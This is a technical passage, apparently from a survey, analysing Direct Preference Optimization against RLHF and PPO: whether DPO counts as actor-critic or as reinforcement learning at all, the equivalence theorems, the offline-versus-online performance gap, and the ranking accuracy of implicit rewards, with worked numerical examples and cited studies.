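DPO also does not sample responses from its policy, so it can leave errors that an actor-critic method would correct. In an earlier example with three responses, A, B and C, the data compared only A with C. One policy that minimises the DPO loss on these data gives B a probability of about 0.93, although B's true reward is only 0.693 and its optimal probability is 0.316. An actor-critic method with this policy would sample B most of the time and receive its reward. After the KL penalty (at β = 1), the reward is about −0.44 for B and 2.95 for each of A and C. The average under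 the policy is −0.21, so B has an advantage of −0.23 and the others have advantages of about +3.16. The update would therefore lower B's probability. DPO makes no such correction because B does not appear in its loss.

### The instability argument

Rafailov and colleagues place DPO outside the actor-critic family and call it "RL-free". They use their framework to explain why methods such as PPO can be unstable. Their explanation concerns baselines, which are numbers that an algorithm subtracts from the reward before computing the policy gradient.

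Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 11 and 10. The program estimates how raising the log-odds of the better response would change expected reward. If it samples the better response, the estimate is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and if it samples the worse one, the estimate is 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, 0.25, is correct, but each estimate is off by 5.25. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards changes the estimates to 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which are both 0.25. A baseline that depends only on the prompt can greatly reduce the noise, and it never changes the average because the average of ∇ log π under the policy is zero.

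Rafailov and colleagues rewrite RLHF's second stage as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the optimal policy π*. The objective then becomes the average of

r_φ(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The middle term acts as a baseline. Since it depends only on the prompt, leaving it out does not change which policy is best, but can make the gradient noisy and learning unstable. PPO can learn a value function to use in its place, though this may be hard to optimise. Some earlier projects subtracted the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as estimating the missing term from one sample. DPO's reward needs no baseline because its normalisation condition sets Z to one.

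This is mathematically correct, but the term is not an ideal baseline throughout training. In the example with A, B and C, β log Z is 0.642. At the optimal policy, each response's reward minus its KL penalty equals this value, so subtracting the baseline leaves no noise. At the start of training, however, the average penalised reward is 0.485, and a critic that had learned this average would fit the current policy better.

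The argument also explains less about DPO than it seems to. DPO avoids this noise mainly because it never estimates a gradient from sampled rewards, and it would avoid the noise whether or not its reward was normalised. The argument does identify a drawback of having a critic. PPO has to learn an extra function that keeps changing, and errors in that function affect the policy.

### The DPO gradient and the policy gradient

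Both gradients raise the log-probability of some responses and lower that of others, but they differ in what determines the size and sign of each change.

In DPO, the label determines the sign of the coefficient on each response's log-probability gradient. The coefficient's size is β times the weight derived earlier, which measures how badly the model ranks the pair. The weight is 0.88 if the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 points lower than the rejected one's, and 0.12 if it is 2 points higher. A pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones get the same weight if the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the same in both pairs.

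An advantage instead compares a response with the policy's average. In the earlier example of whether 91 is prime, the advantages of whole answers, ignoring the KL penalty, are +1.8 for "No" with the right reason, −0.2 for "No" with the wrong reason and −1.2 for "Yes". If "No" with the wrong reason is chosen over "Yes" in a preference pair, DPO raises its log-probability, whereas the policy gradient lowers it because the answer is worse than average, though better than "Yes".

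The gradients look more alike if a policy gradient method also works with pairs. Suppose the policy samples two responses, y₁ and y₂, and the program uses the penalised reward of each as the baseline for the other. The estimated policy gradient is then

½ · [ (r₁ − r₂) − (r̂₁ − r̂₂) ] · ( ∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards and r̂₁ and r̂₂ the implicit ones, which enter through the KL penalty. The second factor is the one in the DPO gradient. If labellers prefer y₁ with probability p, averaging the DPO update over their labels gives

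β · [ p − σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂) ] · ( ∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x) )

The table compares the first factors for C and A, where the true gap is ln 4, p is 0.8 and β is 1.

| Implicit reward of C minus that of A | DPO weight if the label favours C | DPO factor averaged over labels | Policy gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

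Both averages reach zero when the implicit gap equals the true one, and both change sign when it exceeds the true gap. The policy gradient factor grows without limit as the error grows, while DPO's factor cannot exceed β. The methods differ more in which pairs they compare. A policy that samples its own pairs will sometimes compare the wrong reason with the right one, which makes the wrong reason less likely. DPO makes that comparison only if the dataset contains it.

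### Variants and borderline cases

The number of networks does not determine whether a method is actor-critic. PPO with a shared trunk uses one network with two output layers, one for the policy and one for the value. In Schulman and colleagues' Atari agents, for example, the policy and value function shared most of their early layers. Such a PPO agent is still actor-critic because the value layer learns to predict how much reward the current policy will receive.

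Soft actor-critic is a test case for the third condition. It trains its Q-function on a buffer of old and new experience, so much of the data comes from earlier versions of the policy. However, the training target for Q includes the value of what the current policy would do next, so the method still evaluates the current policy. In the classic DPO setup, the data can also be said to come from an earlier version of the policy, because the SFT model wrote the pairs and training starts from that model. But DPO never uses those pairs to evaluate the policy.

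Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), widely used to train reasoning models, drops PPO's value network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If four answers to the question about 91 earn 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, and the rewards differ from it by +2, 0, −1 and −1. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The average estimates the current policy's value from that policy's own behaviour and is used to update it, so on a literal reading GRPO meets all four conditions. However, GRPO discards the estimate after each update. Konda and Tsitsiklis consider a very similar case, in which a critic's parameters start afresh in every episode. They relate this case to REINFORCE, a classic actor-only algorithm, and say that it involves no value function learning because nothing carries over from one episode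 to the next. By that standard, GRPO is actor-only.

In online DPO, the current policy generates the pairs, which supplies the missing sampling, and the updates resemble the paired policy gradient above. The method still has no critic, because the model that labels the pairs evaluates finished responses and does not predict the reward the policy will receive. Online DPO is therefore best described as actor-only reinforcement learning with a preference loss.

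Developers can also use an explicit reward model to relabel a fixed dataset and then run ordinary DPO on it. The reward model may improve the labels, but the policy's behaviour during training still has no effect on the data.

| Method | Learns the current policy's value | Trains on the policy's own responses | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with separate critic or shared trunk | Yes | Yes | Actor-critic |
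| Soft actor-critic | Yes | Yes, including old ones | Actor-critic |
| GRPO | No, estimates it afresh each time | Yes | Actor-only |
| Online DPO | No | Yes | Actor-only |
| DPO, with original or relabelled pairs | No | No | Offline preference fitting |

The implicit reward can still serve as a separate component in reinforcement learning, as in PRIME, where it worked better as a reward than as a value estimate.

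### Whether DPO is reinforcement learning at all

Papers differ even on the broader question of whether DPO is reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls DPO "a reinforcement learning approach", while *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) groups it with methods that use supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

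Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, try to resolve the confusion by sorting methods according to what their losses compare. PPO and soft actor-critic bring the policy closer to an optimal one, which requires access to the reward. Other methods compare the implicit reward with the true reward, or the gap between two implicit rewards with the true gap. DPO compares predicted preference probabilities with the observed preferences, so it needs the least information about the reward. Su and colleagues prove that the idealised losses for these comparisons all have the same optimal policy, given the same reference model and responses sampled from the current policy.

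DPO uses a fixed dataset, and they call it the offline version of their preference loss. This loss averages the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities over pairs generated by the current policy. They show that this loss equals the DPO loss plus two terms, one of which arises because the policy no longer matches the source of the data. They therefore conclude that DPO optimises towards a different policy from the one Rafailov and colleagues derived.

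That conclusion is too strong, because two losses can differ and still have the same minimum. The optimal policy predicts the preference probabilities correctly for every pair, so it minimises the average loss whichever pairs the dataset contains. If the data cover all the responses and the network can represent the optimal policy, DPO has the same minimum as the online loss. The source of the pairs matters when one of these conditions fails, as in the earlier examples of a response missing from the data and a policy with a single parameter.

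The online loss has its own weakness if a program also differentiates through the sampling. Two identical responses have a preference probability of one half under any reward, so a policy could bring the loss close to zero by writing the same response almost every time. Treating each new batch of pairs as fixed data removes this incentive.

Su and colleagues' framework establishes that DPO addresses a reinforcement learning problem, maximising reward under a KL penalty, but not that DPO solves it by reinforcement learning. Nachum and colleagues describe the usual form of reinforcement learning as learning through trial and error in an environment, and offline DPO involves no trials. Researchers can therefore reasonably count DPO as reinforcement learning if they classify methods by objective, but not if they classify them by procedure.

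### Fitting a reward through its optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO in a way that avoids the dispute. In their description, DPO fits a Bradley-Terry reward model by maximum likelihood, using a form of reward whose optimal policy is the network itself. This explains why DPO needs only one network and no second stage, without assuming that the network contains a critic. The description also applies unchanged when DPO trains on tokens instead of whole responses.

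The reinforcement learning method closest to DPO is inverse Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning receives rewards from an environment and searches for a Q-function that satisfies the Bellman equation for them. Inverse Q-learning fits a Q-function that would produce an expert's behaviour, then rearranges the Bellman equation to find the reward. Since every set of logits is the optimal Q-function for some reward, DPO never has to solve the Bellman equation. It only has to find a Q-function that the network can express and whose rewards make the recorded labels probable. Unlike inverse Q-learning, DPO learns from preference labels, which can be informative even when both responses are poor. An expert's behaviour can be used to infer a reward only if the expert acts nearly optimally.

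## Whether DPO reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning

DPO is derived from the objective that RLHF optimises, so with ideal training the two methods should produce the same policy. But in most comparisons since 2024, training on fresh samples from the policy has worked better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Researchers have proved when the two methods should agree, but still dispute why their results differ in practice.

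### The equivalence theorems

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward model. A global one takes the whole response and returns a single score, as the explicit reward model in RLHF does. A local one adds up a policy's log-probabilities for the response's tokens, so every policy defines one local reward model.

Their Theorem 2.2 assumes that the global and local reward models can express the same set of functions and that training always finds the exact optimum. It leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Under these conditions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs.

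To see why, suppose the best-fitting reward is log π′(y | x) for some policy π′. The second stage then maximises

E[ log π′(y | x) ] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π′)

where H is the entropy and the average is over responses from π. The maximum is at π = π′. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that was already contained in the reward, and direct fitting would have found it in one step.

Theorem 2.3 includes the reference model again, with β = 1. If the reward is log π′, the optimal policy is now proportional to π_ref · π′, and a network that can represent both factors may be unable to represent their product. The theorem therefore also assumes realisability, meaning that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. RLHF and DPO then have the same solution.

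Both theorems hold even when the data is poor. In the earlier example where the pairs compare only A and C, DPO leaves the probability of B undetermined. An explicit reward model trained on those pairs also leaves B's reward undetermined, and if it scores B too high, reinforcement learning on that model will produce B too often.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO perform equally well, even when neither can express the true reward, if the explicit reward model can express exactly the functions of the form β log(π/π_ref), up to a shift for each prompt. Both methods then fit the same functions to the same labels, so they arrive at the same reward, and the DPO policy is already optimal for it. This condition is demanding because even a reward model that shares the policy's architecture has a linear layer where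 the policy has token probabilities, so the set of functions it can express may differ.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires RLHF's optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. This condition can fail if the reference model strongly favours the worse response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response 10% and the other 90%, the true reward gap is ln 4, and β is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds by four, which gives 31% and 69%, so it still favours the worse response. But with labels at the Bradley-Terry rates, the DPO loss has its minimum at the same 31% and 69%. The two methods therefore still agree, and the example shows a weakness in the objective they share. They diverge when every label favours the same response, since DPO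 then keeps widening the gap between the two responses, but that happens with any reference model.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

The theorems fit the data-processing inequality, a general principle from information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model trained on preference pairs contains at most the information in those pairs. When it ranks fresh samples from the policy, the new labels are predictions and add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues add that sampling is unnecessary in principle, because a program could compute the optimal policy from the reward model by working backwards through all possible responses, as in the two-token example.

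On this view, RLHF is an indirect method that can only lose information. If it still produces better policies, that must be because of how finite networks learn from finite data, or because one of the theorems' conditions fails.

The argument applies only if the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO. A program that runs tests on generated code supplies new information with every sample, and so does a reward model trained on a larger dataset. Comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning that uses such a signal do not test whether the two methods are equivalent.

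### Comparisons since 2023

The first results favoured DPO. In the DPO paper's summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which the preference data did not include, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%. In the film review experiment, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO was trained on the true rewards from the classifier.

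Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. That cannot explain DPO's lead in the runs where PPO received the true rewards. In those runs PPO had at least as much information as DPO and had the same objective, so it must have failed to optimise that objective fully. The 2023 results are stronger evidence that PPO was hard to run well than that DPO's solution was better.

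*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) worked on PPO's implementation and found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue, safety and code. Shi and colleagues also cite a comparison on the Tulu 2 models in which PPO beat DPO when the reward model was good.

Several papers from 2026 compare offline DPO with an online form of DPO instead of PPO. In the Apertus 1.5 experiments described earlier, the online form was about six points better at following instructions. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) ran the same comparison on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The online version had a higher win rate against the original model under all five automatic judges, ranging from 60.0% to 82.5%, compared with 57.1% to 73.3% for the offline version. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) tries to narrow the gap while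 keeping training offline. It trains an explicit preference model and uses the model's probabilities as softer labels for the pairs.

### A controlled comparison

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, sampling and tuning, and in whether they use a value network, so a gap between them could have many causes. Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences by using DPO's loss for the reinforcement learning route too. They worked with Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained a policy with offline DPO and, separately, an explicit reward model with an added linear layer, both from the same SFT checkpoint and the same human preference pairs.

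For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both routes used the same hyperparameters. The researchers had tuned offline DPO carefully enough to score well above earlier published results, so it was a strong baseline.

Starting from the SFT model and taking the same number of gradient steps, online DPO still beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data varied. A round of online DPO also improved the policy that offline DPO had produced, and improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The reward model used in online DPO was trained only on labels that the offline DPO policy had also trained on.

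Online training might merely have exploited quirks in GPT-4o's judgements, so the researchers also measured an objective that combines the likelihood of the data with the KL penalty and does not use a judge. The round of online DPO improved this objective too.

### Coverage and responses outside the data

One explanation is that offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model. RLHF estimates its KL penalty from the policy's own responses, so the penalty covers any response the policy starts to produce more often. DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset.

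*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that every policy RLHF can reach from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses probability 0.5 each and a third probability 0, and labellers always prefer the first to the second. A policy that gives the third response probability 0.9 and the first 0.1 has a DPO loss of zero. RLHF would never choose this policy, because the KL penalty on the third response is infinite.

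Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that such examples need unanimous labels and arbitrarily large errors in the implicit reward, and they show that small errors are enough. With the same reference model and β = 1, suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two responses are each too low by 0.1. The probabilities of those responses then add up to e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the objective is minus infinity, even though its implicit rewards are nearly correct for every response in the data.

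A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the KL divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference probability of the third response were 10⁻²⁰, that response alone would add about 4.2 to the divergence.

Their general result uses a coverage constant C, the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts, responses and policies under consideration. If the average squared error of the learned reward is ε, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε. For DPO, the policies under consideration include every possible policy, whereas for RLHF they include only those near the reference model, because the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. C is therefore never larger for RLHF than for DPO, and can be much smaller.

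This separation requires the explicit reward model's scores to be bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third response an unbounded score. They consider that unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO has no natural place to impose such a limit.

Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still scored below the published results for PPO.

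Poor coverage also does less harm if the network generalises well. Suppose a policy gives the best, middle and worst of three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ), starting from θ = 0, and the data compare only the middle response with the worst. DPO raises θ to favour the middle response over the worst. At θ = 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so both responses in the data have become less likely, while the probability of the best one, which never appeared in the data, has doubled. Song and colleagues use a linear example like this to explain how DPO can improve a model while the chosen responses lose probability. The improvement depends on the shared parameter matching the true order of the responses, which it did not do in the earlier example with D, E and F.

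Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the coverage paper, accept that weak regularisation contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole cause. They note that HyPO adds the missing penalty but does not close the gap to online methods, and that SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. Their own experiments also used the same regulariser for both routes.

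### On-policy sampling

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested coverage directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, either on the relabelled pairs (offline) or on the policies' own samples (online). A 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same pairs ranked the online samples.

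Both the online and offline policies improved at first and then got worse as they drifted from the SFT model. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning does not explain the difference.

They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When the order was shuffled, the new policy did little better on three of the four datasets than one trained on the ordinary offline pairs. Light shuffling did no harm at first, but heavy shuffling hurt performance badly. Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the gap in these experiments, because the shuffled data contained the same responses and labels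 as the online run.

Higher-quality responses did not help either. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Having at least one response in each pair from the SFT model, where training starts, helped most. A plausible reason is that comparisons are most useful when they concern the policy's current mistakes, which change during training.

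Swamy and colleagues reply that, by the information argument, the reward model's labels on fresh samples are redundant, so it is unclear how they could help. They also consider whether redundant samples make the optimum easier to find, as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when it already has a unique solution. When they tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset and nearly tripling the online data, the win rate hardly changed.

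That reply is not decisive. The data-processing inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data, but the shuffled and ordered datasets contained the same pairs and still produced different policies. Adding prompts also tests the effect of more online data, not the effect of using data that match the current policy.

Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues fits the on-policy account well. To test whether explicit reward models benefit more than policies from varied training data, they replaced the human preference data, which came from many models, with samples from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the SFT model then only roughly matched offline DPO, as expected if on-policy sampling matters, because the offline pairs already came from the model being trained. But a further round of online DPO still improved the offline policy, which counts against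 varied data as the explanation. This improvement is also consistent with the on-policy account, because the policy had by then moved away from the SFT model.

How much sampling matters may depend on the loss and the size of the model. When Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With the original loss, the gap between shuffled and ordered data narrowed as policies got larger on two of the three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline data and online training also narrowed, though more slowly.

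Developers can get part of the benefit without continuous sampling. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with offline DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. The SFT model makes several attempts at each task, a language model scores them, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs. These pairs match the policy at the start of training but not later.

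### Simple rewards and complex policies

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a model that judges paths only has to learn that a path reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than any other, whereas a model that produces such a path has to know which way to turn at every junction.

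They propose that preference learning is often like this. Reward models and policies may be equally large, but networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions first, and need fewer examples to learn them. If the true reward is simple, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward function. The second stage then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search all policies. Their Theorem 3.1 states that if the second stage loses nothing, RLHF gives the same result as DPO-style fitting restricted to that smaller set of policies.

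A policy's logits form a Q-function, so converting between the policy and the Q-function takes only a logarithm or an exponential. But deriving either one from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's change of variables does not avoid this problem, so a network trained with DPO has to learn the solution from the preference pairs, even if the reward is simple.

The researchers first checked whether rewards were in fact easier to learn. They trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint on the same data: a global one with a linear layer, a local one that adds up log-probabilities without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. The global model classified held-out pairs best, the local model came second and the DPO reward last. The same order emerged when each model picked the best of many new summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy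 also picked summaries about as well as models of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. (Experiments described in the next section challenge this as an explanation of ranking accuracy.)

They then looked for tasks where the gap between online and offline DPO should disappear. One was writing two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. The other rewarded summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words they share, in order, with a human-written reference. To compute this reward exactly, a judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and could then copy it out, so judging is no simpler than writing. On this task, online DPO brought no improvement, and a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

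Both predictions came true, but other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them much better, and the coverage account also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model cannot infer the wording of reference summaries it was not given. It would therefore rank new samples poorly, and training on those rankings should not help, regardless of what caused the original gap.

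Tang and colleagues' results on shuffled data are also hard to reconcile with the complexity account. An explicit preference model labelled those pairs, so the offline policy was learning from whatever simple function that model had found, yet on most datasets it still performed well below the online policy. Simplicity may explain why the reward model is worth training, while on-policy sampling determines how much the policy learns from it. Swamy and colleagues claim only that the complexity hypothesis has the least evidence against it of those they considered. It also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited preference data, which their experiments were too small to show.

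### When a model cannot express its target

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation but a policy or reward network that is too limited. They measure performance by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward, and find that the better method depends on which network is too limited.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
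|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimal policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too weak but the policy is not, RLHF loses information in its first stage and DPO avoids the loss. If the policy is too weak but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available, whereas DPO can end up with a worse one, as it did with the one-parameter policy for D, E and F. Shi and colleagues construct a case where even online DPO with a specially designed sampling method ends up with the same inferior policy as offline DPO. If both the reward model and the policy are too weak (the bottom right cell), RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the two have exactly the same limitations, and online DPO can then outperform both.

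To test the predictions, they trained GPT-2 Large on a safety dataset, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and linear layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to having weakened the reward model more.

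They expect a weak policy to be the more common problem. An explicit reward model only has to represent the reward, while a DPO policy has to represent a Q-function for each token, which depends on both the reward and everything the reference model might write next. This is a different argument for the complexity account, because it concerns what a network can express even with unlimited data.

With limited data, the mixing can also hide a simple structure in the reward. Shi and colleagues analyse two-token responses where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A method that exploits this can learn the reward from n comparisons with an error of about k log d / n. The DPO policy spreads the same information over all d features, and its error is at least about d/n. They cite a study in which 4.2 to 7.5% of features mattered. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is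 about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO, provided the constants omitted from these formulas are similar.

The proof does not establish this advantage for the practical method. Searching for the best small set of features takes too much computation, and the efficient alternative has an error bound that shrinks only with the square root of n. That bound is weaker than DPO's own for the very large samples where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. In experiments with between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, however, an explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and its lead was larger with less data.

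Shi and colleagues conclude from these cases that, in general, differences between the policies come from differences in the quality of their rewards. This is because RLHF with exact optimisation finds the best available policy for its learned reward, and a DPO policy is always the best one for its implicit reward. But accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs is a poor measure of reward quality. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies classified 60 to 70% of the pairs correctly and online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

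## How well the implicit reward ranks unseen responses

A policy can generate good responses and still incorrectly rank pairs of responses from other models, as Tang and colleagues' online policies did. The implicit reward's rankings therefore have to be tested separately from the quality of the policy's responses before the reward is used to measure preference. The usual test is ranking accuracy on preference pairs held out from training.

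### Ranking accuracy

The ranking accuracy of a reward is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, with each tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, as does the implicit reward before training, when every score is zero.

Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the implicit reward scores the preferred response higher. The undetermined shift for each prompt and the factor β don't affect it. It ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards, and disagreement among labellers limits how high it can go. If labellers pick the better response 80% of the time, even the true reward will match only 80% of their labels.

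When developers use a reward to label new pairs or to pick the best of several samples, it has to rank responses it was not trained on. High accuracy on the training pairs is weak evidence that it can do this well, since a large network can fit almost any labels.

### Lin and colleagues' comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They trained both kinds of reward on each of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested every reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

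On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, so neither had a real advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. For example, with Gemma-7B trained on a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, the implicit reward was 75.3% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 71.7% for the explicit model, but 66.3% accurate on the other datasets, compared with 68.3%.

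Changing the dataset affected accuracy far more than the choice of reward did. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, accuracy fell from about 77% to 66% for explicit rewards and from about 77% to 63% for implicit ones.

The other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback and had two Llama 3 models write new answers for GPT-4 to label. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. But after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit one on two of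 the five other datasets.

They then tested how the choice of reward affects a policy by running DPO in rounds. In each round, Gemma-2B generated eight responses to every prompt, either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new preference pair. The first DPO run had raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% with the explicit reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit reward.

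Ranking accuracy may not explain all of that difference. A policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so training it on labels from that reward mostly reinforces the changes it has already made. An explicit reward model is a separate function, so it can rank responses differently from the implicit reward even when the two are equally accurate.

### Recognising a solution without being able to write one

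Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. When the two kinds of reward are trained from the same language model on the same pairs, they differ only in how they compute the score.

Razin and colleagues disprove one suspected explanation, that writing a correct response is harder than judging one and an implicit reward has to learn both. This seemed plausible because raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability. But suppose we start with any reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Each correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than each incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect, yet the total probability of answering correctly has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With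 β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to solve a problem once in a billion attempts would now solve it about seven times.

The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. To test whether it would, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, but finding one is hard in large networks. In a network of ten points with a single cycle, 20 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings of the points trace it, so a random guess succeeds about once in 181,000 attempts.

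One experiment used networks of ten points, each network with at least one cycle, and paired an ordering of the points that formed a cycle with one that did not. Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 such pairs and tested on 200 more. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward 98.0%. When asked to write a cycle for each network, the model with the implicit reward gave no correct answers, even for the networks it had trained on. Only one answer was sampled per network, so its chance of success may not have been exactly zero, but it was clearly tiny.

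An implicit reward can therefore recognise correct responses even if its policy cannot write them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why reinforcement learning produces better policies may still hold, as Razin and colleagues accept, because a policy does have to write responses. Implicit rewards may also need more data to rank responses well on some tasks, as Shi and colleagues' safety experiments suggest.

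### How one training step changes other scores

To find a better explanation, Razin and colleagues calculated how a training step on one pair changes the reward of another response, ȳ. They simplified the problem by freezing the network's internal states and training only the last layer.

In an explicit reward model, the last layer is a single vector, and the reward is its inner product with the internal state h at the end of the response. A step on the pair (y_c, y_r) changes the reward of ȳ by

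Δr(ȳ) = η · w · ⟨ h(ȳ), h(y_c) − h(y_r) ⟩

where η is the learning rate and w is the weight of the pair, the same logistic weight as in the DPO gradient. The words in ȳ matter only through h(ȳ). Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar internal states, so a step that raises the reward of the chosen response usually raises that of a paraphrase as well.

For an implicit reward, the last layer has a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. The change in the reward of ȳ is then a sum over all pairings of a token a in ȳ with a token b in the training responses. Pairings with the chosen response count positively and those with the rejected response negatively. Apart from the factor η · w · β², each pairing contributes

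ρ(a, b) · ⟨ h_a, h_b ⟩

where h_a and h_b are the internal states just before the two tokens. The coefficient is

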